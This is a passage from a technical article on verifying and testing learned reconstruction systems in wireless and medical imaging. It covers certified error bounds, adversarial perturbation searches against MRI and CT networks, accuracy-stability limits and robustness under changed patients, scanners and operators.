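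Le and colleagues suggest that a receiver could recompute its certificate whenever the channel changes, since the calculation takes well under a second. But the calculation needs the original image and the transmitted symbols, which the receiver doesn't have, so the receiver could recompute certificates only for stored reference images. The transmitter has the image and the symbols, so it could certify each image before sending it if the receiver reported the SNR and phase error.

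### How much noise the certified set contains

A range of three standard deviations contains 99.73% of Gaussian noise on one axis. Le and colleagues state that this figure isn't a joint one. For the certificate to apply, the noise has to stay within the range on all 512 axes at once, and the probability of that is

0.9973⁵¹² ≈ 0.25

About three in four noise draws therefore fall outside the set. The proof doesn't cover these draws, though their errors may still be within the bound, since a slightly larger noise value on one axis may do no harm. The table gives the joint coverage for all three decoder sizes.

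| Decoder | Real axes | Noise draws inside three standard deviations | Standard deviations needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64 | 84% | 3.78 |
| Medium | 384 | 35% | 4.20 |
| Large | 512 | 25% | 4.27 |

This is easy to correct, because widening the range from 3 to 4.27 standard deviations has the same effect as reducing the SNR by about 3 dB. The verifier can compute the usual three-deviation certificate for 27 dB and use it at 30 dB, where it covers 99% of noise draws.

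The box-shaped set also fits Gaussian noise poorly. In 512 dimensions, the noise vector nearly always has a length close to 22.6 standard deviations, while the corners of the three-deviation box are 67.9 from the centre. The box includes vectors that practically never occur, and it leaves out most of those that do. A ball with a radius of 24.3 standard deviations would contain 99% of draws, and linear relaxation can handle balls as well as boxes. The ball's bound is almost three times tighter than the box's for an output that depends equally on all 512 axes, but about eight times looser for an output that depends on a single axis.

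All these percentages assume independent Gaussian noise. Interference that arrives in bursts could take the received symbols out of either set far more often.

### How certificates compare with classical guarantees

The verifier computes a certificate from the trained weights and the stated input set, so the proof doesn't depend on what the training data contained. A badly trained network gets a large bound, but the bound is still correct. Classical theorems are independent of training data in the same way. However, someone has to show by other means that the stated set contains the inputs that occur in use, as with the noise limit in sparse recovery.

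Classical guarantees usually cover many more signals. The one-number linear estimator with a gain of 0.909 has an error of −0.091x + 0.909n, so the error can't exceed

0.091 · |x| + 0.909 · |n|

This bound holds for every signal x and is the tightest possible in terms of |x| and |n|. The sparse-recovery bound holds for every sufficiently sparse signal. The decoder's certificate holds for only one image, so certifying ten images provides no guarantee for any other image.

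Statistics can partly close this gap. If 299 images drawn at random from a population all have certified errors below a limit, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of images in that population have certified errors above it. At a tenth of a second per image, the calculation would take half a minute. The result combines a proof about the noise with a statistical estimate about the images, and a shift to a different kind of image would affect only the estimate.

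At low SNR, the worst-case approach fails for any receiver. In QPSK, for example, the real and imaginary parts of each symbol are 0.71 or −0.71. At 7 dB, three standard deviations of noise amount to 0.95, so a box of noise that size includes a case in which the noise reverses the sign of every received value. No receiver, classical or learned, can recover the data in that case. Real links work at 7 dB because the noise reverses only about 1.3% of the values on average, and an error-correcting code can repair those. A classical analysis of such a link therefore computes the probability of failure. A worst-case certificate over a box of noise suits cleaner signals, or small errors from other sources such as phase.

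### Other wireless networks and the limits of current tools

Researchers have certified several other learned parts of radio systems. *A Method to Verify Neural Network Decoders Against Adversarial Attacks* (Shen and Li, 2025) uses interval analysis to bound the effect of deliberate interference, within a given power range, on networks that decode error-correcting codes. *Certified Robustness of Antenna Selecting Neural Networks for Massive MIMO Wireless Communications* (Kim, Lim and Choi, 2025) certifies a network that chooses which of many antennas to activate.

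Earlier in 2026, much the same team had verified a longer chain of an encoder, a decoder and a network that classifies the received image (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*). They allowed for blur in the image, noise in the channel and interference from a trained attacker network, all at once, and proved 263 of 600 claims (44%) that the classification stays correct. They could prove about half the claims with 16 numbers transmitted per image, but almost none with 64. The verifier disproved some of the remaining claims by finding an attack and left others undecided, so the low count at 64 reflects both the weakness of the system and the limits of the tools.

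An annual competition gives the best picture of what current tools can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines α-CROWN's linear bounds with splitting. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds without splitting, decided 1,551 problems and proved only 544 claims. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since the winner's machine had a GPU and the simple entry's did not.

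The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. One image generator has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary. For the largest network, an image classifier, some problems change a single pixel and others change all 150,528 input values (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to verify than simple feedforward networks. One set of problems uses vision transformers that classify images in which all 3,072 input values can change. The team that proposed these networks kept them shallow and narrow because of the difficulty, so they have at most 76,000 parameters. The competition also includes larger networks that contain vision transformers,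 but only four or five of their inputs vary.

Verifying a network can take too long even when the network was trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers, on which α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 claims within 1,000 seconds each. Those 2,994 attempts would take about 35 days if run one after another. The claims covered changes to each pixel of at most 3% of the brightness range.

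DeepRx, a neural receiver with 1.23 million parameters, is well within the competition's range of sizes. But its input, a received grid of 312 frequencies by 14 time steps on two antennas, contains 17,472 real numbers, and noise changes each of them by far more than 3% at ordinary SNRs. Certifying a small learned component inside a classical receiver, such as a channel estimator, is more realistic, although a bound on the channel estimate would not by itself bound the block error rate.

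A certificate also depends on the verification software being correct. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. The competition organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so there may be more false proofs. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but real devices round numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

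Le and colleagues wrote their own verifier for the image decoder. Its bounds matched those of an established library on ordinary ReLU networks, but the library didn't support the decoder's activation function, so the comparison didn't test the new code for that function. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to output, with each positive answer, a proof that a separate program could check.

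## Searching for the worst input

A certificate gives an upper bound on a network's error, but verification tools often can't produce a useful one for a large network. Testers can also find a lower bound on the worst-case error by using an optimisation program to search for the small change in the data that damages the output most. This search works on very large networks and, with more effort, on classical methods.

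### What the search maximises

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, write the search as an optimisation problem. For a reconstruction method F, a known signal x and noise-free data Ax, they look for the perturbation u that solves

maximise over u: ‖F(Ax + u) − x‖, subject to ‖u‖ ≤ η

The program starts with a random u and computes the gradient, the direction in which changing u raises the error fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, shortens u if it has grown longer than η, and repeats. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the network's parameters and reduce the error. Since the error can have many local peaks, Genzel and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the worst result.

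Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, had used a different objective. They mostly perturbed the image instead of the data, and looked for the image change r that maximises

½‖F(Ax + Ar) − p‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The second term penalises large changes, and λ sets how strongly. The reference p is either the true image x or F(Ax), the network's output before the change. The distance from x measures error, and the distance from F(Ax) measures instability. With F(Ax) as the reference, even a change that improves the image counts as damage.

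Perturbing the image makes it easy to show that a change is too faint to see. But this objective sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size, so it is hard to compare two methods at exactly the same size.

### Comparing the perturbation with measurement noise

A worst-case perturbation matters in a hospital only if something in the scanner could produce it. Genzel and colleagues measure a perturbation by dividing its length by the length of the data vector. This is a better criterion than whether the perturbation is too faint to see, which depends on the viewer and the display. A ratio of 1% corresponds to noise at an SNR of 40 dB, 3% to about 30 dB and 8% to about 22 dB. A tester can compare these figures with the SNR of real scans.

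A perturbation found by search is still less likely than random noise of the same length, because the search also chooses its direction. One of Genzel and colleagues' simulated MRI scans has 10,941 complex measurements, or 21,882 real numbers. Suppose a linear method magnifies one direction by a factor of 90 and leaves all the others unchanged. A perturbation of length 1 in that direction causes an error of 90, while random noise of the same length causes an error of about 1.2, because its component in that direction is typically only about 1/148 of its length.

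A perturbation should therefore be compared with the noise in its own direction. If each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the noise in any one direction also has a standard deviation of σ, while the whole noise vector is about 148σ long. A harmful perturbation of length 2σ is well within the range of ordinary noise. One of length 148σ is as long as the noise vector, but noise will practically never reproduce it.

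Genzel and colleagues point out that opponents rarely tamper with patients' scans. A radio receiver, however, can face a jammer. The total length then matters more because the jammer can try to choose the direction.

### Six networks and three tests

The debate about worst-case perturbations in image reconstruction largely began with a study by Antun and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2020. They tested networks in three ways. First, they searched for tiny perturbations. Second, they added small but clearly visible structures to the image, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether these survived reconstruction. Third, they changed the number of measurements. The table lists the outcomes, with a dash where the main article doesn't describe one.

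| Network | Data | Tiny perturbations | Small added structures | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% of measurements | Severe false features | Preserved | Better images |
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | Image lost in noise-like artefacts | Preserved | Can't accept a change |
| MRI-VN | MRI with 15 coils, 15% | Severe false features | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | Clear but more moderate artefacts | – | Worse images |
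| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines, trained only on ellipses | – | Lost completely | Much worse images |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | – | Heavily blurred | Worse images |

Deep MRI preserved the added letters and symbols, although it had trained on heart scans without any. But it was highly unstable under tiny perturbations, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. In the third test, extra information made a learned system worse, as it did when DeepRx failed with a third pilot.

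For Deep MRI, the smallest perturbation may be the most worrying because it produced a wrong image that still looked plausible. The largest distorted the image so badly that a doctor would reject it.

Antun and colleagues also ran a classical sparsity-based method on the perturbed data, and its images were hardly affected. The data therefore still contained enough information for a good image, so the errors came from the networks. This doesn't show that the classical method is more robust, because they built the perturbations for the networks.

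Comparing two methods on a perturbation built for only one of them can mislead. Suppose method 1 multiplies changes in the first coordinate by 10 and leaves changes in the second as they are, while method 2 multiplies changes in the second by 10 and leaves changes in the first as they are. A perturbation of 0.1 built for method 1 gives it an error of 1 and gives method 2 an error of 0.1. Method 2 looks ten times as robust, but a perturbation built for method 2 would reverse the ranking.

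Antun and colleagues used the classical method only to rule out a problem with the data. They wrote that harmful perturbations might be rare in practice, and that only large statistical tests could establish whether they are.

### Running the search against a classical method

Genzel and colleagues ran a separate search against each method. They compared more than 25 networks, which they trained themselves using over two years of GPU time, with a classical method called total-variation minimisation. Of the images that fit the data, this method picks the one with the smallest sum of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. The tasks ranged from 256-number signals to simulated CT images and knee images from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI scans.

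In every task, they found the networks at least as robust as total variation. On the knee images, the networks had lower errors at all perturbation sizes. The gap between the errors caused by worst-case and random perturbations was similar for both methods, so greater sensitivity to worst-case perturbations isn't unique to learned methods.

The comparison favoured the classical method, total variation, in two ways. Genzel and colleagues tuned it to each noise level, which a hospital could not do for a perturbation it didn't expect. The search against total variation was also harder to run, because it needed gradients through an iterative solver. They shortened the solver to make this feasible, but a weaker search makes a method look more robust than it is.

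While training the networks, they added fresh random noise of varying strength to the measurements. This can matter a lot. When they trained the same iterative network on handwritten digits without noise, its error rose steeply once the perturbation reached about 15% of the data's length.

Medical training data often lack this noise, though the lack is easy to miss. Developers commonly take a complete scan, compute the reference image from it, and then delete some of the measurements to create the network's input. The remaining measurements agree perfectly with the reference image because both contain the same noise. Genzel and colleagues therefore recommend adding artificial noise even to real measurements.

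Genzel and colleagues suspected that the earlier failures occurred because the networks were trained without noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP failed even though Antun and colleagues list it as trained with white noise on its measurements. AUTOMAP also learns to invert A from data instead of using a known formula, but this doesn't necessarily make a network fail, since Genzel and colleagues tested a network of that type and found it robust. The amount of training noise may have made the difference, though neither group isolated its effect.

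Swapping the perturbations between methods gave different results in each direction. At 8%, the perturbation built for an iterative network caused false ellipses in the network's output and the same ellipses in the total-variation image, so the search had in effect added ellipses to the measurements. Perturbations built for total variation did not damage the networks' output in the same way, so testing with only those would have made the networks look more robust than they were.

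A robust reconstruction doesn't protect the software that uses it. Genzel and colleagues passed reconstructed digits to a neural network that classified them, and searched for perturbations that changed the classification. They found such perturbations for every reconstruction method, including total variation, even though a person could still read the digit in the images shown in the paper. If a hospital feeds reconstructed scans to diagnostic software, the search should cover both the reconstruction method and the software.

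### False structures in newer networks

Later studies have found failures in newer types of network. In *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many small steps while keeping it consistent with the measurements. They built perturbations for two other networks and applied them to the diffusion model, rather than searching the diffusion model itself, which evaluates its network 2,000 times per image.

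A perturbation with 1% of the data's length was enough to distort the grey matter in a reconstructed brain. Nobody had optimised it for the diffusion model, so the model's true worst case at that size is at least as bad. But Han and colleagues didn't run a classical method on the same data, so we can't tell whether the search had put the false structure into the measurements, as it did with the ellipses. They only hypothesise that total variation might be more robust.

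Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, drew a short white line in the middle of a reconstruction and searched for a perturbation of the measurements that would make the network produce the line and leave the rest of the image unchanged. They minimized the sum of the squared difference from the target inside the line's region and the squared change outside it. No measurement could change by more than 0.000001 in the data's own units.

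They attacked two public networks on fastMRI knee and brain scans. One was a U-Net, which cleans up a crude reconstruction made by a plain inverse Fourier transform, and the other was a VarNet, which alternates between learned corrections and steps towards the measurements. The perturbations changed the crude reconstruction by about 1 to 2%. The U-Net's brain images changed by 76% on average, with a very wide spread, and the VarNet's by 10%. On knee scans taken with several coils, the VarNet did worse. Its images changed by 42% and the U-Net's by 23%.

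A short line can't account for changes this large. Buğday and colleagues report that the distortions often spread far beyond the target, altering the shape of the knee joint or looking like brain folds that didn't exist. The experiment is therefore better evidence of general instability than of the ability to insert a chosen feature. The researchers also treated very small final values of the objective as a sign of success, but those values depend on the units of the image.

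They also tried to detect the false structures by comparing each network's image with a total-variation image from the same data, but PSNR and two other standard scores had almost the same distributions for clean and perturbed data. They never searched for perturbations against total variation, so their results can't be used to rank the two approaches.

Buğday and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they chose the direction of each perturbation and did not compare its size with measured scanner noise. To support the claim, a tester would have to add many random draws of realistic noise and count how often false structures appear.

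Buğday and colleagues report findings that seem to contradict those of Genzel and colleagues. They write that the field has reached no consensus, and note that Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel had found classical methods vulnerable to tailored perturbations too. Differences in training could explain much of the conflict. Buğday and colleagues used two public networks that others had trained on fastMRI data, probably without added noise, whereas Genzel and colleagues trained their own with noise. Retraining the two public networks with noise and repeating the attack would test this explanation.

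### The trade-off between accuracy and stability

Some instability is unavoidable in any method that recovers fine detail. Suppose two signals x₁ and x₂ are a distance d apart, but their noise-free data differ by at most h, and a method F recovers both to within e. Going from x₁ to F(Ax₁), then to F(Ax₂), then to x₂ covers at least the distance d. The first and last steps are at most e each, so the two outputs must be at least d − 2e apart. Their inputs differ by at most h, so the method's Lipschitz constant L satisfies

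L ≥ (d − 2e) / h

With d = 1, e = 0.05 and h = 0.01, the constant is at least 90. The argument doesn't depend on how F works, so it applies to classical methods as well as networks.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) prove a bound of this kind in *The troublesome kernel*. The kernel is the null space of A, the set of patterns that the scanner can't measure, and problems arise when the difference between two images lies close to it. If x₂ is x₁ with a tumour added, a perturbation of length h can turn the healthy patient's data into the sick patient's. A method that recovers both images will then show a tumour that isn't there, and the reverse perturbation will make it miss a real one.

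A classical method can avoid the limit only by failing to recover the difference between the two images. If its constant is L, its error on at least one of them is at least (d − Lh)/2. With d = 1, h = 0.01 and L = 5, the images it returns for the healthy and the sick patient differ by at most 0.05, so at least one has an error of 0.475 or more.

The sparse-recovery theorem is consistent with this, because its condition on A excludes such pairs. If A changes the squared length of every difference between two sparse signals by at most a quarter, then h is at least 0.87d, and the limit requires a constant of only about 1.15. Classical methods can also be accurate but unstable. For example, a pseudoinverse recovers a pattern exactly even if A shrinks it to a hundredth of its size, but it magnifies noise in that direction a hundredfold.

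A large Lipschitz constant is not always a defect. With h = 0.01 and noise of 0.001 in the critical direction, a constant of 90 turns the noise into an error of about 0.09, which is small compared with a feature of size 1. But if the noise is 0.01, even the best rule for deciding from the data alone which of two equally likely signals produced them will be wrong 31% of the time. In that case, only more measurements, less noise or other knowledge about the patient can help.

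Users can get more stability by accepting a larger error. Raising e from 0.05 to 0.4 lowers the required constant from 90 to 20. This fits the argument in *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) that networks seem unable to combine very high accuracy with stability, but can be robust relative to the noise when the noise is large.

Some learned methods appear to gain stability without losing performance. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes one that restricts the network's Lipschitz constant locally. This is consistent with the limit on combining stability and performance if no two test images have nearly identical data. Averaging performance over ordinary images may also hide the loss of a few rare features.

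The choice of measurements affects h, and therefore the trade-off. Genzel and colleagues compared two MRI sampling patterns, one with radial lines and one with parallel lines. The parallel pattern kept more of the data (23% against 17%), but perturbations caused more visible line-shaped artefacts with it, both when a network reconstructed the images and when total variation did. The two sets of images differed in quality, so the comparison is approximate. Still, a scanner maker may gain more robustness by changing the pattern than by changing the network.

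The limit can also help interpret a failure. Suppose a perturbation u adds a false structure v to an otherwise correct image. If Av is close to u, the image with the false structure fits the perturbed data, and a method that avoids the error may have to miss real structures of the same kind. If Av is much larger than u, the output does not fit the perturbed data, and a better method could avoid the error without missing real structures.

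### What a search can prove

Once a search finds a failure, anyone can confirm it by running the system once on the perturbed data, regardless of how the search found the perturbation. The reported error is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error for that signal and perturbation size. It doesn't measure how often the failure would occur in use.

A search that finds no large error does not prove that none exists. Suppose a faulty estimator returns its input y, except that it adds 1 whenever y is between 0.049 and 0.051. The true signal is 0, and perturbations may be up to 0.1 in either direction. From almost every starting point, a gradient search ends at one end of the range, where the error is 0.1. The largest error is about 1.05, but it occurs in the faulty interval, which covers only 1% of the range. With 100 random starts, the chance that at least one begins inside that interval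 is about 63%. If the fault required two inputs to be in such intervals at once, the chance would drop to about 1%.

Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that their searches found the worst perturbations. They offer some indirect evidence, which is that the same search found the steep rise in error in the network trained without noise. This kind of check is useful for any tester, because a search that misses a known or deliberately planted weakness gives little evidence that no others exist.

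A search can also fail because the software hides the gradient, for example by rounding values between two steps. The system then looks robust although its worst case hasn't changed. One way around this is to borrow perturbations from a similar network, as Han and colleagues did. However, a borrowed perturbation that does no harm is even weaker evidence of safety than a direct search that finds nothing.

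Searches and certificates complement each other when both are feasible. For the radio image decoder, a search over the certified set could find larger errors than the over-the-air test did, which would narrow the gap between the largest error found and the certified bound.

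## Testing under changed equipment, subjects and settings

Worst-case perturbations rarely occur by chance, but patients, scanner settings and alignment change every day. A tester can also change them deliberately, one at a time.

The tester changes one physical factor, such as the size of the patient, and keeps everything else fixed, so that any loss in performance has only one possible cause. The learned system and a classical method then process the same data before and after the change. The tester should report all four results, because a network that loses 10 dB may still beat a classical method that loses 3 dB if it was more than 7 dB better before the change. Finally, the tester looks for a measurable property of the data that separates harmful changes from harmless ones, and can use it to predict the effect of changes that nobody has tried.

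New data can also be harder for every method. To check this, the tester can train a second copy of the network on the changed condition. If that copy does no better on the same test data, the drop in performance comes from the data being harder, not from the condition being absent in training.

### A CT denoiser on newborn-sized phantoms

Developers train CT denoisers mostly on adult scans, so scans of children are an obvious test. Nelson, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran this test in *Pediatric-Specific Evaluations for Deep Learning CT Image Reconstruction and Denoising Techniques* (2023). They trained REDCNN, a published denoising network, on seven adult exams, then simulated scans of phantoms, which are test objects with known contents, from adult size (292 mm across) down to newborn size (112 mm). They used a phantom of plain water to measure noise, one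 with inserts of known density to measure sharpness and accuracy, and a third containing faint discs.

The researchers simulated scans of the adult phantoms with an adult protocol and of the smaller ones with a protocol adjusted for children. They reconstructed images from the simulated detector readings using filtered back projection, a classical method, and compared the images before and after denoising.

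The network cut the standard deviation of the noise by 60% on adult images without losing sharpness in high-contrast detail, but it made no difference to image quality on the smallest phantoms. Nelson and colleagues also report noise levels for two simulated patients with realistic anatomy, measured in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT brightness scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. The noise fell from 48 to 11 HU in a man 355 mm across, but went from 48 to 49 HU in a newborn. Since the noise started at the same level in both, its initial strength can't explain the difference.

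The newborn's image is no worse than the classical one, but a hospital could still do harm by relying on the adult result to lower the dose. With filtered back projection, the noise variance is inversely proportional to the dose, so a scan at 16% of the usual dose has 2.5 times the usual noise standard deviation. If the network removes 60% of that noise in adults, their images have the usual noise level. A newborn's image at 16% of the usual dose would still have 2.5 times the usual noise, because the network would not reduce it.

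The comparison shows how much the network improves on filtered back projection at each patient size, but not whether a classical denoiser would also improve newborns' images less.

### Why a smaller field of view changes the noise

The newborn scans also had a smaller field of view, the width of the region the image covers. *Pediatric-Specific Evaluations for Deep Learning CT Denoising*, a fuller abstract of the phantom study, attributes the drop in performance to this difference, because field of view affects noise texture.

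A CT image typically has 512 by 512 pixels whatever its field of view, so each pixel is 0.66 mm wide in an adult image covering 340 mm and 0.24 mm wide in one covering 125 mm, which would suit a newborn. How fine the noise is in millimetres depends mainly on the reconstruction kernel, the filter that filtered back projection applies to the detector readings. One common sharp kernel passes ripples 1.8 mm long at half strength. Such a ripple spans 2.7 pixels in the adult image and 7.3 pixels in the newborn's.

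REDCNN receives pixel values but not the width of the pixels. In its adult training images, the noise varied over a few pixels, and slower variations were more often anatomy that the network had to preserve. In the newborn's image, the noise varies slowly from pixel to pixel, so the network probably preserves it too.

A classical smoothing filter with a width fixed in pixels would have the same fault, but an engineer can specify that width in millimetres and rescale it for each patient. REDCNN has 1.8 million parameters, and no single one of them sets the smoothing width.

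Body size and field of view changed together in this experiment. To separate them, a tester could reconstruct the newborn's detector readings again with a field of view of 340 mm. If the denoising then worked, the field of view would be the cause of the failure. Using that field of view would be a poor remedy in practice, because the newborn would fill only a third of the image's width.

### Predicting failure from the noise power spectrum

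Researchers at the FDA had predicted this kind of problem before the phantom study. In *Performance of a deep learning-based CT image denoising method*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained versions of REDCNN on images with different scan settings, then tested each version on images with matching and mismatched settings. They changed only one setting in each comparison.

| Setting | Versions compared | Shape of the noise spectrum | Effect of a mismatch |
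|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction kernel | Sharp; smooth | Changes | Much smaller reduction in squared error |
| Slice thickness | 1 mm; 3 mm | Unchanged | No significant difference |
| Dose | 25% only; mixture of 17–80% | Unchanged | The 25% version does slightly worse at higher doses |

The noise power spectrum shows how the noise divides between coarse and fine patterns. To measure it, Zeng and colleagues simulated 50 scans of a water phantom and subtracted the average image from each, which left only noise. They averaged the squared magnitudes of the noise images' Fourier transforms. They expressed frequency in cycles per pixel because the network works in pixels.

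A lower dose raises the whole noise spectrum but keeps its shape. A thicker slice averages neighbouring slices, which also preserves the shape within each slice. A different kernel changes the shape, and it was the only one of the three settings that caused a large loss. The version trained on smooth images removed almost none of the finest noise in sharp images, which remained visible as a tiny checkerboard pattern, because its training images contained hardly any noise that fine. Scans of a physical phantom on a real scanner showed the same effect.

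From this, Zeng and colleagues predicted that changes in tube voltage or patient table speed would do little harm, but that a much smaller or larger field of view would be harmful. The phantom study later confirmed the prediction for small fields of view. This makes the spectrum a useful screening tool, since measuring it requires only a water phantom.

The evidence still comes from one network and a few settings. The spectrum also describes only the noise, so it can't predict the effect of new anatomy. Zeng and colleagues warn that a network trained on abdomens may do worse on heads, even with identical settings.

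The dose labels may also be somewhat inaccurate. The researchers made the mixed-dose images by blending full-dose and quarter-dose scans, and their formula treats the noise in the two as independent. But the quarter-dose scans were simulated, and if the simulation added noise to the full-dose data, as is common, both scans share some noise. The images labelled 80% would then correspond to a dose of about 57%. This wouldn't affect the conclusions about the kernel or slice thickness.

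### Testing whether a faint target can be found

Less noise does not always make an image more useful for diagnosis. The FDA therefore publishes a low-contrast detectability test, which scores whether a faint target can be found. The tester scans or simulates a water-like cylinder containing four discs. The smallest is 3 mm wide and 14 Hounsfield units (HU) brighter than its surroundings, and the largest is 10 mm wide but only 3 HU brighter. The tester then cuts small regions with and without a disc out of the images.

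A program called a model observer stands in for the radiologist. It reduces each region to a few numbers that describe coarse and fine detail, and learns from examples which weighting of these numbers best separates regions with a disc from regions without one. It then uses that weighting to score new regions. The scores are summarized by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random region with a disc scores higher than a random region without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect detection 1.

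To see whether the denoiser helps, testers can compare the AUC for its images with that of filtered back projection at the same dose. They can also estimate how far the dose might be reduced by comparing denoised low-dose images with classically reconstructed images at a higher dose.

Zeng and colleagues simulated 200 scans with discs and 100 without, at five doses. Denoising clearly improved detection of the 10 mm disc but barely changed the AUC for the 3 mm and 5 mm discs. For small targets, a large cut in noise can therefore be a very misleading guide to how far the dose could be lowered. In the FDA phantom study, which used a different model observer, denoising gave no advantage in the smallest patients.

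A network can also pass the detectability test while failing other tests. On sharp images, the version of REDCNN trained on smooth images had a larger squared error than the version trained on sharp images, and it left the finest noise in place. Yet it made the 10 mm disc significantly more detectable. Zeng and colleagues explain that the discs consist almost entirely of coarse detail, so fine noise hardly affects their detection. In patient images, the same version smoothed the anatomy too much and lost some small features. The researchers recommend adding tasks that depend on fine detail, such as judging the shape or size of an object.

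The observer is given the location where each disc would be, so a hallucinated disc elsewhere in the phantom wouldn't affect the score. The test uses only a uniform background and one phantom size, and FDA cautions that the results don't transfer directly to clinical tasks on specific patients.

FDA's *Pediatric IQ Phantoms* extends the test to phantom diameters from 80 to 400 mm. By default, the discs shrink along with the phantom, so a disc that is 5 mm wide in the standard 200 mm phantom is only 2.8 mm wide in a newborn-sized one. To test whether a 5 mm lesion is visible in a newborn, the tester has to keep the disc at 5 mm.

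Networks trained only on patient scans may behave unusually on plain cylindrical phantoms. FDA therefore intends the phantoms for comparing performance across sizes, not for estimating it in real patients. The simulated scanner also leaves out scattered X-rays, so FDA recommends checking the conclusions with physical phantoms.

### Giving the software the wrong measuring operator

In the CT tests, the reconstruction software had the correct scanner geometry. *InverseNet* (Yang and Yuan, 2026) tests reconstruction when the measuring operator A in the software no longer matches the equipment. It simulates three cameras that record fewer measurements than there are unknowns. A spectral camera captures 28 colour bands in one exposure through a patterned mask and a prism. A video camera combines eight frames in one exposure using a changing mask, and a single-pixel camera measures a scene through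 a series of light patterns.

The errors were modest for real hardware. In the spectral camera, for example, the mask was shifted by 0.5 pixels in one direction and 0.3 in the other and rotated by 0.1 degrees, and the prism spread the colours 1% too far. The table gives the PSNR in dB for the classical method and the network with the best ideal score on each camera. It also includes a second network for the spectral camera. In the last column, the software had the true operator.

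| Camera | Method | No error | Wrong operator | Loss | True operator supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | GAP-TV (classical) | 24.34 | 20.96 | 3.38 | 21.72 |
| Spectral | MST-L (network) | 34.81 | 20.83 | 13.98 | 27.33 |
| Spectral | HDNet (network) | 34.66 | 21.88 | 12.78 | 21.88 |
| Video | GAP-TV (classical) | 26.75 | 15.81 | 10.94 | 26.01 |
| Video | EfficientSCI (network) | 35.39 | 14.81 | 20.58 | 27.38 |
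| Single-pixel | FISTA-TV (classical) | 28.06 | 18.51 | 9.55 | 26.21 |
| Single-pixel | ISTA-Net (network) | 31.85 | 19.02 | 12.83 | 27.45 |

The best networks lost more image quality than the classical method on every camera. On the video camera, the classical method moved ahead of all the learned ones. This lead has little practical value, because its PSNR of 15.81 dB means a typical error of 16% of the brightness range, against 18% for EfficientSCI. On the spectral camera, MST-L fell just below the classical method, but HDNet stayed ahead. On the single-pixel camera, ISTA-Net kept a small lead.

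Yang and Yuan advise using classical methods where calibration is impractical because, they say, these methods have "3–5× smaller" losses. Their figures show a difference that large only for the spectral camera, where MST-L lost about four times as many decibels as the classical method. The ratio is 1.9 for the video camera and 1.3 for the single-pixel camera.

HDNet doesn't use the mask as an input, so correcting the mask in the software can't help it. It still lost almost 13 dB, because its training data came from a correctly aligned camera. An auditor can't conclude that a network is insensitive to A just because A isn't one of its inputs.

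When given the true operator, the network with the best ideal score on each camera beat the classical method but still scored 4 to 8 dB below its ideal score. In practice, engineers have to estimate the operator from the data. For the video camera, Yang and Yuan tried 81 possible mask shifts and chose the one whose reconstruction best fitted the data. This recovered the whole loss on two test videos, but they had already set the other six sources of error to their true values.

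Checking the fit doesn't work for the single-pixel camera, where the error was drift in the detector gain during the measurement. There are so few measurements that some image fits the data for any assumed drift. Yang and Yuan instead chose the drift that gave the smoothest image, which recovered 86 to 92% of the loss. This assumes that the true image is smooth.

They also shifted the mask in the software when reconstructing from real recordings, and the reconstructions fitted the data worse. They left the end-to-end networks out of this test because no correct images exist for those recordings and a poor fit is hard to interpret for such a network. The networks' large losses were therefore shown only in simulation.

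### Changing the patients and the scanner in MRI

In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) came to a more favourable view of networks. They compared four ways to reconstruct MRI images from a quarter of the measurements: two trained networks (a U-Net and a VarNet), a classical sparse-recovery method, and an untrained network, which starts with random parameters and adjusts them to fit each scan.

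The researchers tested three kinds of change: from one collection of knee scans to another with thinner slices and more noise, from knees to brains and from brains to knees, and from ordinary knee images to difficult ones. To choose the difficult images without favouring any of the four methods, they took the 100 of 995 that a fifth method had reconstructed worst.

All four methods did worse after each change, and their structural similarity scores fell by similar amounts. The methods usually ranked in the same order on the new data as on familiar data.

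The classical method has no training data, but the researchers had tuned its sparsity weight on the original images. To test the change of anatomy, they compared methods trained or tuned on the anatomy in the test images with methods trained or tuned on the other anatomy. Both were scored on the same images, so image difficulty can't explain the second group's lower scores. Every method scored lower on the difficult images, which suggests that those images are hard in themselves.

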